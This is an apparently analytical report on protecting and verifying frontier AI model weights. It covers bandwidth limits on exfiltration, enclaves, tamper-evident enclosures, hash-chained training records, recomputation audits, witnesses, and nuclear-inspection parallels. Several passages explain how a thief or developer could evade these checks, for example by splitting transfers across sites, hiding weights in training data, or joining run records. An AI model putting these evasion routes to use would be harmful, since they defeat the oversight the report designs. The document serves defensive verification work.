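These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection continuously without anyone noticing. In practice he would have to share it with legitimate traffic, which would slow him down and give the developer longer to catch him. If the commercial value of a copy halves every six months, the 16-bit version would lose more than half its value before the transfer finished, though it would be just as dangerous.

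A model is also hard to steal while it is being trained. A new version appears every three hours, so a thief who needs 2.3 days to send out a single update can't keep the stolen copy current. The thief could copy one version inside the network and send it out slowly, but would then have to hide 500 GB there for two months.

The first row of the table shows a risk in combining the two protections. If Egret's sealed checkpoints are stored outside the isolated network, an attacker only needs to get the 32-byte key out, and a limit on outgoing data can't stop something that small. Sealed checkpoints should therefore stay inside the network, even though in theory anyone could store them safely.

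Keeping the model at several sites also weakens the limit. If five isolated networks hold the same model and each allows 100 KB per second, a thief who has compromised all five can take a different fifth from each and finish the 4-bit copy in under 12 days.

### When outputs are as large as weights

The method depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave the network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other controls where it isn't the case.

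A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so 100 KB per second is enough for 25,000 tokens per second. One thousand AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second would need 200 KB per second. The draft suggests sending out only the final answers, without the model's reasoning. If reasoning makes up 80% of the text, the thousand agents would need only 40 KB per second, well under the 100 KB available.

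A popular product needs a connection fast enough for a thief to copy the weights quickly. One million people reading answers at 50 tokens per second need 200 MB per second, and a thief with that connection could take the 4-bit copy in 42 minutes. The draft mainly concerns models that a company uses internally to automate its own research.

Pretraining is the easiest case, since only progress reports need to leave the isolated network. Outgoing data could be limited to far less than 100 KB per second without disrupting training. At 1 KB per second, sending out the 4-bit copy of the weights would take almost 16 years. Reinforcement learning produces much more text, so the practice environments would have to move inside the isolated network too, though they could still run outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

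The draft doesn't set a figure for the limit and lists the right threshold among its open questions. Developers haven't supplied a figure either. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but gave no number. Nevo complained that OpenAI's published framework didn't commit it to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google DeepMind's framework at the time recommended only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments list security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, but state that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

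Companies have a fair reason to keep the exact limit secret, since a thief could use it to work out how long the theft would take. But outsiders then can't judge whether the limit is low enough, and at 100 MB per second, a thief could transfer the 4-bit copy in under an hour and a half.

### Limits the developer sets for itself

An inspector gains much less from isolation than the developer does, because the developer chooses the limit, buys the device that enforces it and can swap that device for an ordinary cable when no inspector is present. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such self-certification means much compared with government certification.

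The encrypted drives are an even simpler way to get a model out. The developer needs an approved procedure for physically carrying out whole models, because large transfers aren't allowed over the network. Two authorised employees have to agree to it, but both work for the developer. Encryption protects the drive if someone steals it on the way, but the developer can still open it when it arrives.

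Isolation would help inspectors more if they controlled the exits themselves. They could install and seal their own rate limiter on every outgoing cable and have staff at the doors to check drives. A building with few cables and doors is easier to watch than a company with offices in several countries. Inspectors would still have to confirm that there are no other outgoing cables, search everyone who leaves for phone-sized devices, and be present from the first day of training.

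### Enclosures that show or resist tampering

The proposed defense against physical attack is an enclosure that the chip's owner can't open unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne develop this idea in their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which the enclosure protects each AI chip and a small processor beside it that checks that the owner follows agreed rules.

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see afterwards that someone broke in, but it can't prevent the break-in. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to the break-in by permanently disabling the chip before the attacker can extract its keys or bypass the rules.

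Whether an enclosure needs to obstruct tampering or only reveal it depends on how a government would cheat. If the government wants to break an agreement secretly while remaining in it, evidence of tampering may deter it because inspectors could find that evidence on their next visit. Broken seals won't deter a government that is ready to leave the agreement, so only an enclosure that obstructs tampering would hinder it.

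Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification because no one could tamper with many devices undetected. That makes sense if the worry is secret large-scale computing, which takes many chips, but making a hidden copy of the weights may take only one chip.

Suppose Egret's cluster has 1,024 enclosures and an inspector checks 100 of them at random. If the developer has opened k of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

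1 − (1 − 100/1,024)^k

The chance of finding at least one opened enclosure is more than 99% if 50 were opened and 64% if 10 were, but only 10% if one was. To be confident of catching a single break-in, an inspector has to check almost all of the enclosures. At ten minutes each, checking 1,024 enclosures takes 171 hours of work, or about a week for a team of five. Checking 100,000 would take one person over nine working years.

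The developer can make the inspector's job easier by limiting what can be extracted from a single chip. If no training chip ever receives K, opening one reveals only a shard of the weights and the keys that chip was using. The few machines that hold K could have tamper-responsive enclosures, and the inspector could check those machines on every visit. The inspector should also check each chip that leaves for repair, because the developer would otherwise have time to open it in a workshop.

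Both sides also have to trust the enclosure. Nevo mentions that the US government has kept some of its anti-tamper technology to itself. A rival government would have good reason to distrust a seal that only Americans understand and might be able to open. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source and outsiders to be able to verify that a device works as intended. The SL5 draft also warns that an attacker who modifies the chip itself at the factory can bypass every other protection.

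The enclosure must also let heat out, rarely raise false alarms and allow for maintenance. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an added cost of 1 or 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and perhaps 20% with support from top leaders.

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of the silicon. The protection appears to be for its Versal line of programmable chips, not the server processors that run SEV-SNP.

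Petrie and Aarne estimate that building their protections into all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, protected chips would replace older ones in frontier training sometime between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. Enclosures fitted to existing chips could be ready much sooner, but an attacker may find it easier to separate them from the chip, and someone would have to guard the chips from the time they left the factory until the enclosures were fitted.

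## Judging a claim that no unencrypted copy was ever made

Egret's developer has finished training and invites an inspector to confirm that the weights never existed unencrypted outside an enclave. The inspector can't observe the absence of a copy, so he can only check the places where cheating would probably leave a trace and, if he finds none, decide how strongly that supports the claim. The table lists seven checks, roughly in the order the evidence arises.

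| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attested initialisation | A run that began from existing weights | Weights that enter later in the run |
| Chain of checkpoint hashes | Missing, altered or substituted stages of training | Anyone who read the weights along the way |
| Commitments to data and code | Undeclared datasets and changed programs | Leaks in code that reviewers approved |
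| Key-release logs | Keys that went to unknown chips or programs | Keys that someone extracted from an approved chip |
| Recomputing sampled segments | A record of training that never took place | Copies from training that did |
| Searches of storage | Copies on the disks searched | Copies on any other disk |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secrets that many people share | Secrets that two or three people share |

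### Following the weights from the first step

The inspector starts with the attestation of the program that drew Egret's random seed. He has read that program and knows it can't import weights at step zero. He can also ask for the starting weights, which don't need to be kept secret because they are random. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives the verifier the full initial state for a similar purpose. Without this check, the rest of the training history could be accurate even if training had started from a model that somebody had already copied.

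Next he needs an unbroken sequence from those random numbers to the finished model. At each save, the enclave hashes the new checkpoint together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, checkpoint n)

If checkpoints are hashed in a chain, altering an early one would change every later hash. Liu and Sharma keep such a chain for individual training steps. Each signed entry covers the data used in the step and the weights and optimiser state before and after it. Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so their software first multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrow table of numbers and hashes the much smaller result. A false update that leaves the hash unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch by repeating the step. For a model with 2 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

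Liu and Sharma's design assumes that the trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but can't forge or alter a small obfuscated program that signs the record. That may be a reasonable assumption about researchers who exaggerate their results, the problem the design was meant to solve, but it is a poor one about a government. Egret's enclaves would sign the record instead, which requires assuming that the trainer can't compromise the hardware.

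A valid chain can also branch. If an operator loads the same checkpoint into two groups of enclaves, each group can produce a valid continuation. Most branches will have an innocent explanation, because every recovery from a crash creates one. The inspector should still try to match each branch to a recorded failure and ask what happened to the abandoned weights.

A reviewer who has a hash of every batch of training data can check whether a particular text was used, such as text written by an older, unencrypted model, which can pass on much of that model's ability to the new one. Hashes of the code let him confirm that the program he reviewed is the one that ran throughout training, including after updates.

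Someone checking the claim uses the key-release logs to compare the chips registered for the run with the chips that received keys, and to look up which program each was running. A key sent to an unregistered server or sent two days after training ended needs an explanation. The log has to come from the key service's own enclave, with its entries chained in the same way as the checkpoints. Otherwise the developer could delete incriminating entries.

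### Recomputing part of the run

Records can be consistent and still describe training that never happened. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a test for this that repeats parts of the run. The trainer divides the run into segments and records the starting checkpoint, data batches and final weights of each. At the end of every epoch (one pass through the data), the trainer combines the hashes of these records into a Merkle tree, which gives one short hash for the whole set and lets anyone prove later that a given record belongs to it.

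The trainer publishes that hash before anyone chooses the segments to check. The choice depends on a random number that didn't exist when the hash was published, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. A verifier then restores the starting checkpoint of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps, and measures how far the result is from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) follows the same order so that the trainer can't change the saved states after learning which ones the verifier will check.

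If Egret's run has 1,000 segments, 100 of them are false and the inspector recomputes 50, his chance of hitting at least one false segment is about

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If only one segment is false, his chance of finding it falls to 5%, and a cheat may need only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "glue-ing" attacks, in which a trainer joins the records of different runs so that the only errors are at the joins. It recommends running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in how much the weights change. If somebody swapped an older model into Egret's run halfway through, that test would be much more likely than the recomputation to find the swap.

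Recomputation is awkward for secret weights because the verifier needs a usable checkpoint, and a careless check would create the kind of unencrypted copy he is looking for. Egret's segments therefore have to run again inside approved enclaves or in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, where the inspector's side supplies and secures the chips and the developer's side controls what information leaves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reduces the amount of material to protect by recording states only at the edges of blocks of layers and steps. The verifier computes everything inside a block when he needs it.

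A successful recomputation would look the same if an engineer had copied the checkpoint onto a drive that evening.

### Disks and witnesses

Stored copies are very hard to find, partly because data takes up so little space, so Baker and colleagues base their approach on computing instead. An inspector can make the search somewhat easier by starting with the hardware. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. One is a complete itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility. The AI counterpart is a list of a data centre's hardware, including its storage units, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority could demand it.

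With such a list, Egret's inspector could check every drive's serial number against purchase and destruction records, and a missing drive would give him a lead. He couldn't track copies of the weights this way, because a copied file has no serial number.

People may know what the disks don't reveal. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

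1 − 0.98ⁿ

That chance is 99.8% for 300 people and 6% for three. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a government that frightens one employee probably frightens the others too. But the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate. A secret training run needs a large team, while one administrator can copy a checkpoint. For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that checks based on staff would be robust against small-scale use of a model. They also warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved in AI development, leaving fewer possible witnesses.

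Interviews should therefore concentrate on the few people who could have made a copy. Who had administrator rights on the key service? Who removed the broken drives, and where did they take them? Did anyone ask for a server to be left off the register?

### A second run with the same recipe

Egret could pass all these checks while the developer had an equally good model in plaintext, because the developer could simply train twice. It has the code and the data. A second run on ordinary machines with a different random seed would give different weights but much the same abilities. "No unencrypted copy of Egret exists" would then be true and of little comfort to anyone. (If the developer also knew the seed and the training were repeatable to the last digit, the second run would reproduce Egret exactly.)

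A second run is expensive, though. On 10,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for 90 days, it uses

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million accelerator-hours

Copying the weights uses almost no accelerator time. If 80 GPUs each hold 25 GB of a 2 TB model and each sends out its share at 10 GB per second, copying takes 2.5 seconds, or 200 accelerator-seconds in total. The second run needs nearly 400 million times as much. Copying a stored checkpoint doesn't use the accelerators at all.

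An inspector can look for the second run through compute accounting, which means measuring how much work the chips did and checking whether the declared jobs explain it. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching sensors for things like power use. An undeclared run might make the declared jobs seem strangely slow or make the chips draw more power than those jobs need. The method is imprecise because the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work can vary from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the software. A developer can also inflate its declared work by declaring the same job twice, adding useless calculations to the declared code, or reporting calculations it never ran.

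The more chips the developer owns, the less visible the second run is. The table shows the second run's share of all available accelerator-hours.

| Registered accelerators | Second run takes 90 days | Same work takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 33% | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 500,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

If the inspector's accounts are accurate to within 5%, he will catch a developer with 30,000 accelerators at either speed, but one with 100,000 only at the faster speed. He will miss one with 500,000. The chips that trained Egret are the easiest to account for, since the key-release log shows when each was running the approved program. Most of the uncertainty comes from the developer's other chips, which may be running thousands of small jobs for researchers and customers. Petrie and Aarne propose secure processors that could count a training run's operations across many accelerators.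 This would be more precise than measuring power, but the count could start only once the processors were installed. Neither method would count chips the inspector doesn't know about.

### An old model inside a new record

A developer with an older model could cheat more easily by disguising it as a new one. Egret's code blocks weight imports at step zero, but the developer could insert the old model at step one. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data instead of calculating an update. The record would show a random start, a declared dataset and a valid chain of hashes, so the developer would get a certificate for a model whose plaintext weights were already in the developer's archive.

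One proposal is to fix the structure of the program so that a developer has no obvious place to hide code that copies numbers out of the data. The developer supplies separate functions for calculating the loss, computing the gradients and turning them into an update. A small framework connects these functions, and they may not access the weights in any other way. The inspector can then replace the gradient function with a trusted one and check whether the results agree.

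The smuggled weights would also be bulky. At 4 bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 TB, so 2 TB of hidden weights would make up over 3% of it. They would look much more like noise than language, so simply counting how often each token appears might expose them. A patient cheater could disguise them as images or scientific data, so the count works best alongside a code review.

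### What an inspector could sign

Bittern is a third invented model. Its developer trained it in 2025, before any agreement existed, gave copies to two testing firms and still keeps the weights unencrypted. Even if inspectors examine Bittern, Heron and Egret in 2027 with all the access they ask for, and find nothing that contradicts the developers' accounts, they can't sign the same statement for all three.

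For Bittern, the strongest statement would be:

> During our visits, we found no copies of Bittern outside the systems that the developer and the two testing firms declared. We do not know whether other copies exist.

The firms may have promised to delete their copies, and their logs may indicate that they did. The inspectors can report the promises and the logs, but these don't justify making the second sentence stronger.

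For Heron, they can add a date:

> Since 24 July 2026, every copy of Heron that we know of has been encrypted under keys that only approved hardware can use. The weights were unencrypted for 158 days before then, and copies from that period may still exist.

Egret's statement can cover the model's whole life, with conditions:

> Egret's weights began as random numbers in an approved enclave, and we found no break in the record from there to release. We found no way for the approved code to output them unencrypted. If the hardware was secure, no unencrypted copy has existed outside the enclaves. We found no sign of a second training run on the developer's registered chips, but we could have missed one that used less than 5% of their capacity.

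The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 make the condition about the hardware a serious one. Even so, the statement about Egret is much more credible than the one about Heron, because the developer could have made a plaintext copy of Heron with an ordinary copy command. To get one of Egret, the developer would have had to defeat the hardware or get leaking code past the reviewers.

None of the three supports a press release saying that no unencrypted copy was ever made. A developer that makes this claim about Egret should print the conditions next to it.

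### Options for models that already exist

Bittern's developer can't change how the model was trained. The easiest improvement is to encrypt the known copies now and limit the claim to the period since then, as in Heron's statement. The inspector can then check the claim from that date on, and the narrower wording discourages everyone from implying more than they know.

The developer can also prove that particular disks no longer contain the weights. The inspector first disconnects the storage system so that it can't keep data on another machine. He then fills it with random data and reads all of it back. If every byte is returned, the system had no room for anything else. At 72 GB per second, the speed at which the Solar Open cluster saved its checkpoints, writing 1 PB takes about four hours, and reading it back should take a similar time.

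The hidden memory in solid-state drives complicates this test. The 124 GB in NIST's example could hold about a quarter of a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, so shredding the drives may be simpler. Either way, the proof covers only declared storage. Erasing or shredding the drives also destroys evidence, because nobody can recompute a segment of training without its checkpoint, so the inspector should take samples first.

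Another option is to wait until the model no longer matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years it would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and the 21.6-million-hour run would need about 89,000 accelerator-hours. A hidden copy of Bittern would then give its holder little that they couldn't get by training their own model.

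But their proposed agreement would stop that progress by restricting both large training runs and research on better methods. If it worked, a hidden copy of Bittern could stay near the frontier for decades. Governments that plan to halt AI development therefore can't rely on old copies becoming obsolete.

Retraining inside enclaves would give the developer a replacement with a record like Egret's. With a 12% slowdown, the 21.6-million-hour run would take 24.2 million hours. This makes sense for a company that wants to protect its future products, especially if it was about to train a new model anyway. But retraining doesn't reduce the risk from Bittern. A government that fears Bittern because the model can help design a pathogen won't be reassured by a second, better-protected model with the same ability.

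For most existing models, the realistic choice is probably to claim only that no unencrypted copy was made after a stated date, and to erase the surplus declared copies. Governments that need more assurance will have to control the chips that could run a hidden copy.

### South Africa's uranium

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a country that secretly built weapons before it agreed to inspections. South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. In 1990 its president ordered their destruction, and by 6 September 1991 engineers had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. Ten days later, South Africa's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force.

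The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that the government then declared its nuclear material without mentioning the weapons programme. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, recalled in an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, that this initial inventory included the ingots from the bombs. Inspectors distinguish between correctness, meaning that the declared items are there, and completeness, meaning that nothing is missing from the list. According to Perricos, the agency had already learned from Iraq and Korea that correctness wasn't enough.

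The agency sent a team to check whether South Africa's nuclear inventory was complete. The team reported in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) that it had seen every place it asked to see and "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. It had also followed up on information it received by visiting an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor. Its hosts described the building as a store and workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear testing at the site.

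Six months later, South Africa's president revealed the weapons programme. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) then described two shafts at Vastrap that South Africa had prepared for underground nuclear tests. The 1992 findings were carefully worded, and the later report does not show that a test took place. But a reader could easily have concluded more from the 1992 findings than they supported, so inspectors of AI models have good reason to write down what they can't rule out.

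The team's main tool was a balance of uranium-235, the type of uranium that weapons need. Enrichment moves these atoms around without creating or destroying them, so

uranium-235 in = uranium-235 in all products and waste + losses

Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.7% uranium-235. The plant must then account for 700 kg of uranium-235. If it has 90 tonnes of depleted uranium left over and its staff record the uranium-235 content as 0.35% when it is really 0.40%, 45 kg will appear to be missing although nobody has taken anything. In South Africa, the material balances of both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies. The operator had measured its enriched uranium reasonably well but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which was worth little.

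After the president's announcement, the team went back through thousands of operating records and technical reports and compared the smaller plant's capacity with the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. The discrepancy at that plant shrank substantially, and the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent. By then, inspectors had made 22 missions to South Africa, which was cooperating fully. According to the Belfer Center, the agency first listed South Africa among the states with no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in its statement for 2010, 19 years after the safeguards agreement.

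Part of this method applies to AI. A training run, like an enrichment plant, needs a large site and a lot of electricity, and it leaves operating records. Inspectors can compare a developer's computing capacity with its declared runs, much as the IAEA compared the plant's capacity with the declared uranium. This limits secret second runs but not copies of the weights, because weights, unlike uranium, can be duplicated.

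A copy of the weights is more like a copy of a weapon drawing. South Africa destroyed most of its classified weapons documents between 17 and 23 March 1993, finishing the day before the announcement. The IAEA's conclusions a few months later cover uranium, facilities, equipment and weapon components, but don't include a finding that every copy of the drawings was gone.

Old records also survived by luck. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep them for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Governments that may want to verify AI models one day could ask developers now to stop deleting their training, storage and access logs. Keeping them would cost little, and nobody can recreate deleted logs.

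### What the verification studies propose

Several studies examine how governments could verify agreements about AI, and they mostly start with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focuses on locating chips, checking that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model. Enclaves help with evaluations by showing that the tested code and weights are the same as those in use, but this doesn't show how many copies of the weights exist.

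To monitor how people use a model, an inspector has to know about every copy. The study therefore suggests keeping the weights in a few buildings throughout training and deployment, with security that outsiders can verify and insiders can't defeat. It warns that such security could take many years to develop. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, likewise says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres.

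Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and describe six largely independent ways to verify them. Only two of the six, network taps and security features built into chips, might also reveal small-scale use of a frontier model. For example, the chips could keep every copy of the weights encrypted so that only other chips with the same security features could decrypt it. Baker and colleagues expect that both methods could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Chips with flawed security features might need replacing, and replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

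*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and governments want to keep some uses of AI secret. It still concludes that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. It proposes combining simple verification devices in ordinary data centres with a special data centre that both sides have checked and that can run confidential calculations. The report lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges, and encrypted models tied to particular devices among the possible mechanisms.

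The studies differ on how ready verification is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the vast majority of its methods need years of research, though inspectors with physical access could often manage without the missing technology. Harack and colleagues consider many kinds of agreement verifiable today, such as those to pool resources, but they don't count rules on what data centres compute among them, so the two studies disagree less about such rules than their tone suggests.

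They disagree more about witnesses. MIRI's study predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective for a wide range of claims, while Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear. The usefulness of witnesses probably depends on what is being hidden, since a training run with hundreds of staff is much harder to keep secret than a drive in a safe.

The studies also set very different thresholds. Baker and colleagues leave out small-scale computing, partly because monitoring it would be more intrusive. The much stricter draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those above 10²², and prohibit more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites.

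Even 16 H100s, with 1,280 GB of memory in total, could run a hidden copy of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. Scher and colleagues designed their framework to stop training before a catastrophically dangerous model exists. They acknowledge that if one already exists, governments will also have to control inference, using more invasive measures.
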